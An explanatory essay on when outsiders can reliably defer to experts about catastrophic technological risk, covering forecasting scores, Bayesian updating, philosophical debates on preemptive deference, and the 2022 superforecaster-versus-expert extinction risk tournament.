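# When is deference to expert judgement about catastrophic technological risk reliable?

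## Judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened

Deference means adopting a view, or moving towards it, because an expert holds it rather than because one has assessed the evidence. People usually have good reason to defer to doctors and structural engineers, because treatments and bridges fail often enough for someone to notice which experts get them right. There is much less feedback of this kind on catastrophic technological risk. Some experts have warned that nuclear reactors, engineered pathogens, certain physics experiments and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each cause a disaster larger than any on record, while others have replied that the danger is negligible. Legislators, journalists and voters still have to form some view, and few of them can check the arguments.

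Opinions about the risk from AI vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher in AI safety, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. General intelligence doesn't enable an outsider to settle the question. The Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he doesn't know how worried to be, while an equally eminent mathematician, Klainerman, calls predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Gowers describes the debate as a stack of layers: the objections that jump to mind, the standard replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. Until recently, he had only objections from the bottom layer, the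 sort that make specialists roll their eyes. A reader who can follow only two layers will tend to agree with whichever side they heard last.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. This report defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people) within a few years, or something at least as bad, including extinction. Reactor meltdowns and laboratory leaks fall far below that threshold, but they are useful evidence because their outcomes are known.

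Researchers define catastrophe differently, and the definition substantially changes the estimates. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the institute had asked about both the 10% threshold and extinction, from any cause, by 2100. Specialists gave a 20% chance of reaching the 10% threshold and a 6% chance of extinction. Superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate past forecasts, gave 9% and 1%. The two groups therefore differ about twofold on the 10% threshold and sixfold on extinction.

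*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) used a broader phrase, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes a future in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control of their affairs. The median AI researcher gave this a 5% probability. Other respondents in the same survey were asked a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it. The respondents evidently did not have settled estimates before they were asked.

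*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a relatively low threshold for a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold. The paper's panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. A headline reporting that experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 would be accurate, but most readers would picture something hundreds of times worse.

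### Degrees of belief, and how to score them

Even with the event pinned down, a figure such as 5% needs an interpretation. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish two. On the frequentist reading a probability is a rate in a record of past events: geologists can count very large volcanic eruptions and divide by the years. No such record exists for human extinction. The figures that people give for AI or engineered pathogens therefore follow the Bayesian reading, on which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes a thing, given what they know. Someone whose degree of belief is 10% would think £10 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens. (For extinction the ticket is only a thought experiment, since no winner could collect.)

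The value of such numbers is disputed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk from AI at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who gives an estimate like that is "just making a wild guess", Axios reported. Rowe and Beard concede that a number can breed overconfidence and that a bad one may do more harm than having none. Karger argues that people who debate policy already rely on forecasts, usually unstated ones, and cannot locate their disagreements until they state their starting points. This seems to justify writing the numbers down, but it doesn't show that they are reliable.

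A record of many forecasts with known outcomes would justify trust. Such a record shows a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match the frequency of events. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events. If about 20 of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level, but if 50 happen, her estimates were far too low. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, the safety researchers Rae and Alexander (2017) apply the same idea to ranges. Someone who makes many claims with 90% confidence, such as that a jar holds between 240 and 260 marbles, should be right nine times in ten.

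A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. The Brier score distinguishes this forecaster from a more informative one. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. Over ten days with three wet ones, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21, while a colleague who says 80% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one scores 0.019. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, whatever the weather.

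### Thirty quiet years

Neither measure is much use for assessing forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a technology causes a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and another puts it at 1 in 100. That tenfold difference could decide whether a government permits the technology. Yet after a year without a catastrophe, their Brier scores would be 0.000001 and 0.0001, both excellent, and after a year with one, they would be 0.998 and 0.980, both very poor.

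Even thirty years without a catastrophe would do little to show which expert is right. If the annual risk is 0.1%, as the first expert says, the chance of thirty such years in a row is 0.999^30, or about 0.97. If it is 1%, as the second says, the chance is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. Thirty such years would therefore favour the first expert by only about 1.3 to 1, and an observer who began evenly divided between the two would end up at 57% to 43%. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take about 250 years without a catastrophe.

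Even this overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. AI systems change from year to year, and most of the warnings concern systems not yet built. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, found that today's systems are incapable of causing humanity to lose control. An alarmed expert and a relaxed one can both accept that finding, and both would then have expected no catastrophe so far. Its absence therefore gives us little reason to believe one over the other.

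Analysts try to get round the shortage of data by studying smaller events that might lead to the large one. Rowe and Beard describe how Martin Hellman used the history of nuclear near misses to estimate the chance of another crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and how Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used past laboratory infections to assess research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Near misses and infections are common enough to count, but estimating the chance that a crisis leads to war, or that one infected technician starts a pandemic, still relies largely on judgement and can add enormous uncertainty. One estimate of the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia had a 90% range from 0.001% to 7%. Rowe and Beard worry that officials will take such a wide range to mean that nobody knows anything, and move on. They think, reasonably, that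 a top end of 7% a year is itself a reason to pay attention.

Extinction risk is also hard to judge from the historical record because nobody survives an extinction to record it. If 1,000 planets each had a civilisation with a 1% risk of extinction every year, about 366 civilisations would remain after a century, and none would have an extinction in its records. If the risk were 0.1% a year, about 905 would remain, and their records would show no extinction either. Rowe and Beard use the term "anthropic shadow" for the resulting tendency to underestimate how often observer-destroying events occur. Philosophers disagree about how large a correction is needed. This bias matters far less for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, because the survivors could record it.

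### Four kinds of judge

With so little feedback to go on, an outsider has to ask what a particular judge could know that others do not. Rae and Alexander list three possible advantages: private information, an understanding of the causal mechanisms, and a general skill at extrapolating from the past to the future. Four kinds of judge often appear in disputes about catastrophic risk, each with a different mix of these advantages.

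A domain expert, such as a virologist or a machine-learning researcher, has specialist knowledge of the technology or hazard. That knowledge lets them reason about unprecedented situations, where statistics are useless, but it does not mean they can estimate probabilities well. Grace and colleagues say they know of no unusual forecasting skill among the experts they surveyed.

An insider works, or has worked, for the organisation that builds or runs the technology, and may have seen unreleased systems, unreported accidents or safety shortcuts. In 2026 a safety researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Readers cannot tell from such a figure alone how much of it rests on things seen inside the company and how much on publicly available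 arguments.

Risk analysts specialise in method. They break an accident down into the failures that would have to occur together, estimate the probability of each, and look for ways an accident could happen that the designers overlooked. They know how such estimates have gone wrong in other industries, but they depend on domain experts for most of the inputs.

Superforecasters earn the title by forecasting accurately, mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. One can expect them to be well calibrated and to look up how often similar things have happened, but not to have special knowledge of reactors or neural networks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters argue with each other for four months. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, they acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented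 events.

One person can hold several of these roles at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, is both a domain expert and an insider. But holding several roles does not make up for the missing record. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing only where the causal mechanisms are local and well understood, and that every form of expertise is weakest where data are scarce and the mechanisms obscure. A metallurgist's opinion of a cracked pressure vessel easily meets the condition for special standing, but nobody's opinion about how the world will cope with machines more capable than people does.

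### Reliable compared with what?

An outsider who ignored every expert for this reason would still have to decide what to think. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the guesses in their own survey are unreliable, but note that educated guesses are what everyone has to work with. The useful standard therefore compares deference with the outsider's real alternatives, which are their own reasoning, a base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past), or no view at all. Deference to an expert is reliable when it is likely to bring the outsider's beliefs closer to the truth than those alternatives would.

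The standard can give different answers for different outsiders. If a class of hazards strikes in 2% of cases, an expert who says 10% every time has a Brier score of 0.026, which looks excellent. Someone with no idea, who says 50% to everything, scores 0.25 and would do much better by deferring to her. Someone who has looked up the base rate and says 2% scores 0.0196 and would do worse by deferring. Nobody can work out these scores for a catastrophe without precedent, so the comparison has to rest on indirect evidence, such as how well an expert has done on questions with known answers.

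The alternatives to expert judgement also have weaknesses. Gowers's experience suggests that an intelligent person reasoning unaided, before reading much on the subject, tends to raise a basic objection that has a known reply. Base rates require a class of similar cases, and for a new technology the answer depends mostly on which class is chosen. Klainerman compares self-improving AI with seventy years of failed attempts to make life from ordinary chemistry, and ends up sceptical. The same essay describes AI solving mathematical problems that had resisted generations of mathematicians, and a reader who took those as the relevant cases would form a different expectation.

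It is hard to decide whether to guard against a catastrophe without taking a view on how likely it is. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing £1 trillion. Comparing costs alone, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. A minister who declines to buy it because the experts disagree has acted as if the chance were lower.

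Asking a chatbot does not solve the problem either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models Grace and colleagues' broad question. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce their training text, including published expert polls, and so may convey a consensus that does not exist. Someone who consults a model is deferring to the experts indirectly, without seeing most of their disagreement.

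How good a judgement has to be also depends on what the outsider will use it for. Rowe and Beard point out that an insurer needs an accurate probability, whereas an official dividing a budget may only need to know which of two dangers is more likely. Even if an expert's 5% estimate deserves little trust, it may still be worth deferring to that expert on whether engineered pathogens are more likely than asteroids to cause a catastrophe.

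## What it means to defer, and how an outsider can identify an expert

How an outsider can identify an expert to defer to depends on what "expert" means. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* distinguishes two conceptions. On the status conception, an expert on a subject is anyone the public treats as an authority on it, such as a professor or the head of a national laboratory. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone whose public statements on the subject have a good record of being right.

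The advice to defer to experts runs into a problem whether expertise means status or reliability. Outsiders can easily see who has status, but some people who have it are misinformed, swayed by politics or grant money, or lying. Reliability would justify deference, but it is hard to judge because an outsider can't check whether someone's past statements were true without another way of finding out the truth. An outsider who has one hardly needs the expert. The philosopher Elijah Millgram makes this point, as does Nguyen in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*.

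Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, replies that lay people can easily identify trustworthy experts on a subject such as climate change. Her criteria are mostly signs of status, and Worsnip doubts they will persuade anyone who already thinks scientific institutions are biased. The criteria can still be good evidence, even if some people reject them. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, also recommends going by advanced training, professional employment and recognition from other specialists. An outsider who relies on these signs will miss a self-taught genius such as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan before his peers recognised him, and will occasionally trust a fraud, but rarely has anything better to go by. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with the status of experts as experts unless there is strong reason to think them unreliable.

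The compromise is sensible where status and reliability tend to go together, and in many fields an outsider can check that they do. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether the prediction was right, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check it. After enough correct predictions, people who have learned no astronomy can tell that astronomers know something. They can also judge mechanics by whether the car starts, and doctors by whether patients recover faster than untreated ones. Once experts pass such tests, outsiders can also come to trust the people those experts train or vouch for.

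Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can evaluate other experts in it. A field is an island if non-experts have no test for expertise in it and it has no link to another field that has such a test. Catastrophic risk easily meets the first condition but doesn't quite meet the second, because nuclear engineers build reactors that supply electricity and AI researchers build systems that visibly work. Those successes show that they understand how the technology normally behaves, but are much weaker evidence that they can say how often it will fail disastrously.

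### Replacing one's own reasons

An outsider who has found an expert still has to decide what to do with their own opinions. Some philosophers think they should set them aside. This is preemption, the strong form of deference, in which the expert's word replaces one's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. Linda Zagzebski, its best-known defender, compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still has other reasons to stop or go, such as the fine or being late, but doesn't base the decision on them.

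The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes it in full before attacking it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. On some class of questions, the expert is right more often than I am.
2. If I weigh her opinion against mine, I will sometimes side with myself against her.
3. In those cases I will go on making mistakes at my own, higher rate.
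4. So I will do best if I follow her every time.

Suppose an expert answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an outsider answers 60 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the expert will be right on about 36 of those. If the outsider overrules the expert on a third of the disagreements, chosen roughly at random, the outsider will typically lose 12 right answers and gain 2. That leaves 80 correct answers, far more than the outsider would get alone but fewer than the 90 they would get by always copying the expert.

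Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments on guessing. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people tend to guess green 75% of the time, so they are right on about 62.5% of flashes. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

According to Worsnip, Michael Huemer holds that ordinary people should not even try to evaluate the evidence on disputed public issues themselves. A milder defence of deference concedes that an ideal reasoner could give their own assessment a very small weight alongside the expert's, but real people overrate their own judgement and may do better giving it none.

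Grundmann's argument in *Preemptive Authority* doesn't depend on counting past successes. His first premise is that if a layperson starts from the expert's verdict and adds evidence the expert has already considered, they will end up with a verdict that is at least slightly different. His second is that this new verdict will most likely be irrational, because the expert has already weighed that evidence and is better at weighing it. He imagines a pupil who hears that, according to Einstein, two events need not be either simultaneous or not simultaneous. The pupil's everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too, so setting it against his conclusion would count the same evidence twice.

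Grundmann attaches three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that they hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the verdict rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. He considers exceptions atypical. His later book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (Grundmann, 2026), defends preemption against the ten most common challenges.

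### Four thousand pills an hour

The best-known challenge concerns absurd advice. In Zagzebski's example, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of their life. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey asks how the patient could come to do so. The advice sounds mad only in light of what the patient already believes about pills, and the doctor's word has supposedly replaced those beliefs. If the patient may still use them, the patient is weighing the doctor's word against other evidence.

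Lackey also finds gaps in Raz's argument. Someone who gave the expert's opinion so much weight that it always prevailed would score as well as the rats without discarding their own reasons. Better still, they could follow the expert except when her claim is highly doubtful. Raz's argument therefore supports giving the expert a great deal of weight, but not ignoring everything else.

Lackey proposes instead that we treat the expert as an adviser, whose testimony is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Philosophers call this a total-evidence view. Jurors do this when they hear an expert for each side. An adviser also owes her listeners an explanation. Lackey thinks outsiders can judge how clearly an adviser explains and how openly she deals with their concerns, even when they cannot tell who is right. They can, but an adviser who does both well may still be wrong.

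Grundmann replies that preemption covers only reasons from within the expert's field. The patient may still consider that they have never heard of a doctor prescribing so many pills, since this is evidence about what other doctors think. In an isolated community with one doctor, the patient might have no such evidence, and Grundmann accepts that it could then be rational to follow the prescription, a conclusion few readers will share.

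He argues more persuasively that a feeling of absurdity proves little. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch. About 85% of people refuse, although switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. The idea that switching helps seems absurd to many people, and so does the idea that a computer program could kill everyone. Unless they can say what evidence supports that reaction, it gives them little reason to dismiss an expert who disagrees.

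### Where the argument weakens

For most everyday questions, preemption and the total-evidence view lead to nearly the same belief. They lead to different beliefs about rare catastrophes, because the premises behind preemption are much less well supported there.

Raz starts from the expert's superior accuracy, but nobody has a record of forecasting technological catastrophes that could establish it. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. This gives little reason to doubt a chemist's account of the benzene molecule, but it matters for estimates of unprecedented disasters, which are extremely uncertain. Expertise in the general subject can't substitute for a forecasting record because, according to *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025),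 a person's authority on a particular question depends on how well founded her belief on that question is. A virologist can have great authority on how a virus enters a cell and very little on whether it will kill a tenth of humanity.

Grundmann's conditions are also hard to meet. Much of the virologist's estimate of the death toll from an engineered pandemic would rest on matters outside virology, such as quarantines, vaccine factories and the behaviour of governments. A civil servant may well know something relevant that the virologist has not considered. With no agreed set of past cases to start from, two people can also reasonably reach different probabilities from the same evidence.

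Experts on these risks often disagree. Lackey points out that if each expert's word replaces all the outsider's other reasons, the outsider has no reason left to choose one expert over another. Huemer would have the outsider suspend judgement.

Preemption remains plausible for the technical questions on which an estimate depends. Worsnip observes that people untrained in interpreting climate data seem to make a mistake when they try to work out the answer from it, even if they get it right. The same goes for a reactor's cooling calculations or the genome of a virus. An outsider can reasonably take a specialist's word on these questions almost outright, while treating the specialist's overall probability of catastrophe as advice.

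Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that one should withhold or revisit deference if the question lies outside the authority's proven domain, if there are signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if one has evidence that the authority plausibly did not consider. He wrote this list for people deciding whether to trust an AI system's output, but it applies equally well to human experts. Two or three of these conditions often hold for estimates of catastrophic risk.

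### How far a warning should move an outsider

Someone who treats testimony as evidence needs to know how much it should change their mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after the testimony = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose an outsider starts with a 5% probability that a new technology is dangerous. They think a certain expert would warn them 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Her warning then has a likelihood ratio of 80/10, or 8. The starting odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and the warning raises them to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%.

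Among 1,000 such technologies, 50 would be dangerous. The expert would warn about 40 of those and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Of her 135 warnings, 40 would be correct, which is again about 30%. Most of her warnings would be false alarms even though she is a good judge, because safe technologies are so much more common.

She reassures the public about the other 865 technologies, and 10 of those are dangerous. Her reassurance therefore lowers the probability that a technology is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%. Whether that is low enough to proceed depends on what is at stake.

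The result also depends on where the outsider starts. Someone who began at 20% and trusted the expert just as much would reach about 67% after the same warning, while someone who began at one in a million would reach only about eight in a million. A total-evidence view handles the doctor with the 4,000 pills in the same way, because the patient starts with excellent grounds for thinking the prescription wrong. But a person who gives an AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance merely because it sounds like science fiction will be just as unmoved by a warning, with much less justification for starting so low.

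The result of this calculation depends mostly on the 80% and 10% figures. If the expert would issue a warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and her warning should change nobody's mind. For an unprecedented catastrophe, outsiders cannot get these figures by counting her past warnings, so they have to estimate them from whatever else they know about her.

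### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five things a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. However, experts have no track record on a catastrophe that has never happened.

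Outsiders can still follow the arguments, since specialists in nuclear power, pathogens and AI argue in public. A novice usually cannot tell whether a technical premise is true or how strongly it supports the conclusion, but Goldman thinks they can still learn something from the course of a debate. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, and he never answers hers, that is some sign that she knows more. An outsider could apply this to the layers of objection and reply that Gowers describes, by checking whether a sceptic has answered the standard replies or only repeated the original objection. Speed and polish are weaker signs, because a witness can be coached in both.

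Surveys make it easy to see whether other experts agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence when they have copied one another. Credentials are also easy to check. Goldman interprets them as a form of agreement, in which established specialists certify that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that its holder understands how to train a neural network, but earning one doesn't require estimating the probability of human extinction.

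An expert's interests are often among the easiest things for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that affects a whole field is much harder to spot, because the other experts an outsider might consult share it.

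An outsider facing a risk with no track record can therefore use four of Goldman's five sources, though each only indirectly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can use such sources to settle conflicts between experts. That pessimism is reasonable if the outsider aims to decide which expert is right, but adjusting a likelihood ratio is a more modest aim. An outsider who learns that an expert has dodged the main objection to her view might cut the expert's ratio from 8 to 3, and the expert's warning would still be worth taking into account.

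### How likely, and how much is too much

Even an expert with an excellent likelihood ratio may have no special authority on what to do. Fileva, writing in April 2020, considers the epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns against COVID-19. They knew how the virus spread, but a lockdown also affects jobs and the mental health of people who live alone, and epidemiologists are not experts on all of these effects. Their recommendation also depended on how to weigh those harms against deaths from the disease, which is a question of value. Fileva concludes that even unanimous epidemiologists would not have had expert knowledge that a lockdown was the right policy.

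Dangerous research raises the same difficulty. Suppose a virologist estimates that an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people, an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Whether the experiment is worth doing depends on its benefits, who would receive them, and whether it is fair to expose people to a risk they never agreed to. A virologist can say a good deal about the probability and something about the benefits, but training in virology doesn't cover how many deaths are acceptable. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral experts at all. Worsnip notes that if there are, they won't always be the experts on the related facts.

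The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for treating oneself as an expert on matters outside one's field. A physicist who speaks as an expert on vaccines is trespassing, and so is a climate scientist who claims special authority on what people owe to future generations. Satta argues that jurors may count an expert witness's identifiable trespassing as evidence against what the witness claims. The trespassing reflects badly on the witness's reliability and trustworthiness, and it may mean that no qualified expert was willing to make the claim.

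That test is too strict if an outsider applies it to every estimate of catastrophic risk. No single field covers the design of a technology, the ways people might misuse it and the response of governments, so anyone who gives an overall probability has to make some judgements outside their own field. A good expert says which parts of her estimate come from her own field and which she has taken from others or guessed.

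Words like "safe" and "dangerous" make this harder, because they combine a probability with a view about how much risk is acceptable. Two engineers may agree that a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year, but one may call it safe and the other dangerous. An outsider who hears only the words will think they disagree about the reactor. It is better to ask each engineer for the probability.

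The same mixture affects how much a warning should change an outsider's estimate of the danger. Suppose a very cautious expert warns 95% of the time if a danger is real and 40% of the time if it is not. Her warning would raise a 5% probability only to about 11%, compared with 30% for the expert in the earlier example. But her reassurance would lower it to about 0.4%, compared with 1.2%, because she rarely fails to warn of a real danger.

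## Whether a forecasting track record carries over to catastrophic risk

Nobody has a track record of forecasting technological catastrophes, but superforecasters have been scored on hundreds of questions about elections, wars and prices, and AI specialists have made many dated predictions that turned out right or wrong. If skill at these forecasts carries over to catastrophic risk, an outsider can use the track records to decide whom to believe.

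### When experience produces good judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had documented the errors of confident professionals, and his colleague in the field Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues predict what happens next, and the professional must have had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. They added that a professional's confidence is a poor guide, because people feel just as sure where neither condition holds.

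An anaesthetist meets both conditions. Bodies respond to a given drug in fairly regular ways, the monitor shows the response within minutes, and she learns from each new patient. So if an experienced anaesthetist feels that something is wrong before she can say what, the surgeon should stop and listen.

Experience prepares a reactor operator for only part of the job. The plant obeys well-understood physics and its instruments respond quickly, so operators learn over years in the control room what normal running and common faults look like. Severe accidents are too rare to learn from in this way. Simulators help, but operators can use them to rehearse only the accidents that the designers imagined. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators who had learned to worry about too much water in the cooling system cut back the emergency supply while the reactor was losing water.

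Someone forecasting human extinction meets neither condition, because there are no past cases from which to learn the cues and no feedback will arrive in time to be useful. Even an experienced forecaster's intuition about extinction therefore deserves very little trust.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but not every forecast depends on it. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, without feedback from an actual extinction. Cases are harder when the forecaster can calculate only part of the risk and has to estimate the rest by intuition.

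### From pundits to superforecasters

The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical extrapolation.

Tetlock's next project had more encouraging results. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered with a team of online volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. They named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023). The project won the tournament. Its best method of combining forecasts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, as Tetlock and colleagues reported in *Forecasting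 tournaments* (2014). The pooled forecasts of superforecasters had a Brier score about a quarter lower than those of regular forecasters, based on figures in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024).

The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm for pooling forecasts beat a thinly traded prediction market among intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. People often describe this result as superforecasters beating the analysts, which makes the comparison sound cleaner than it was.

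The superforecasters succeeded on a particular kind of question. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. A question about human extinction by 2100 falls outside both ranges.

### The 2022 tournament

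The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to compare superforecasters directly with experts. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. They considered 59 questions, some about extinction and others about topics such as AI benchmarks and the price of hydrogen.

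Karger described the four stages in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that experts and superforecasters could argue with each other and revise again.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of other teams and had a last chance to revise.

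Participants also wrote more than five million words of explanation. Teammates voted on whose comments were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

Paying for accuracy was harder. For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the institute set money aside and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

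The incentive to report one's true belief almost vanishes at the low probabilities that matter for extinction. A forecaster who believes 0.4% but says 3% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0007. She also can't collect a prize in 2100 for being accurate. The institute therefore asked for two further predictions that it could check straight away, namely how the superforecasters and the other experts would each answer the long-run questions.

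There is some evidence that paying people to predict what superforecasters would say produces good forecasts. Karger's team gave short-run questions to 1,500 members of the public, divided into three groups. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But superforecasters are known to be accurate on short-run questions, so predicting their answers is a good way to predict the truth, and nobody knows whether that also holds for questions about extinction.

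The estimates for catastrophe and extinction from any cause hide large differences between risks. The figures below are medians from the end of the tournament. For AI and nuclear war, the expert column gives estimates from specialists in that risk.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
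| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

Extinction here meant the human population falling below 5,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, so a catastrophe that left a few survivors in a bunker would still have counted as extinction.

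In the last row, experts and superforecasters agreed about asteroids, where there is a record to count from. If experts simply exaggerated every danger, or if superforecasters gave a low probability to anything dramatic, the two groups should have differed there too. They disagreed where there was no such record, so the gap reflects how each group fills in missing data.

The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that people who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. The dangers may be linked, since a world that handles one badly may handle the rest badly too, or some people may be more pessimistic than others. Karger says the data can't distinguish these explanations. In either case, someone's estimate for AI partly reflects a general view of how fragile civilisation is, and expertise in machine learning does little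 to support such a view.

### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill with probabilities would combine into a shared estimate. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still roughly eight times as high, down from twelve times. Karger doubts that persuasion caused all of this movement, because participants were also following the news.

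Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely thinks the danger will come from much more powerful systems would forecast the same way. They also found that these participants overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk despite months of discussion, which is stronger evidence of bias.

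The discussion may also have been too thin to change minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster unusually worried about AI, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions each and encouraged them to look at more, which left little time for the main disagreements about AI. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants recalled waiting a week for a reply to a comment, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning.

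Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. An outsider who deferred to an expert whose figure came from Ord was in effect deferring to Ord.

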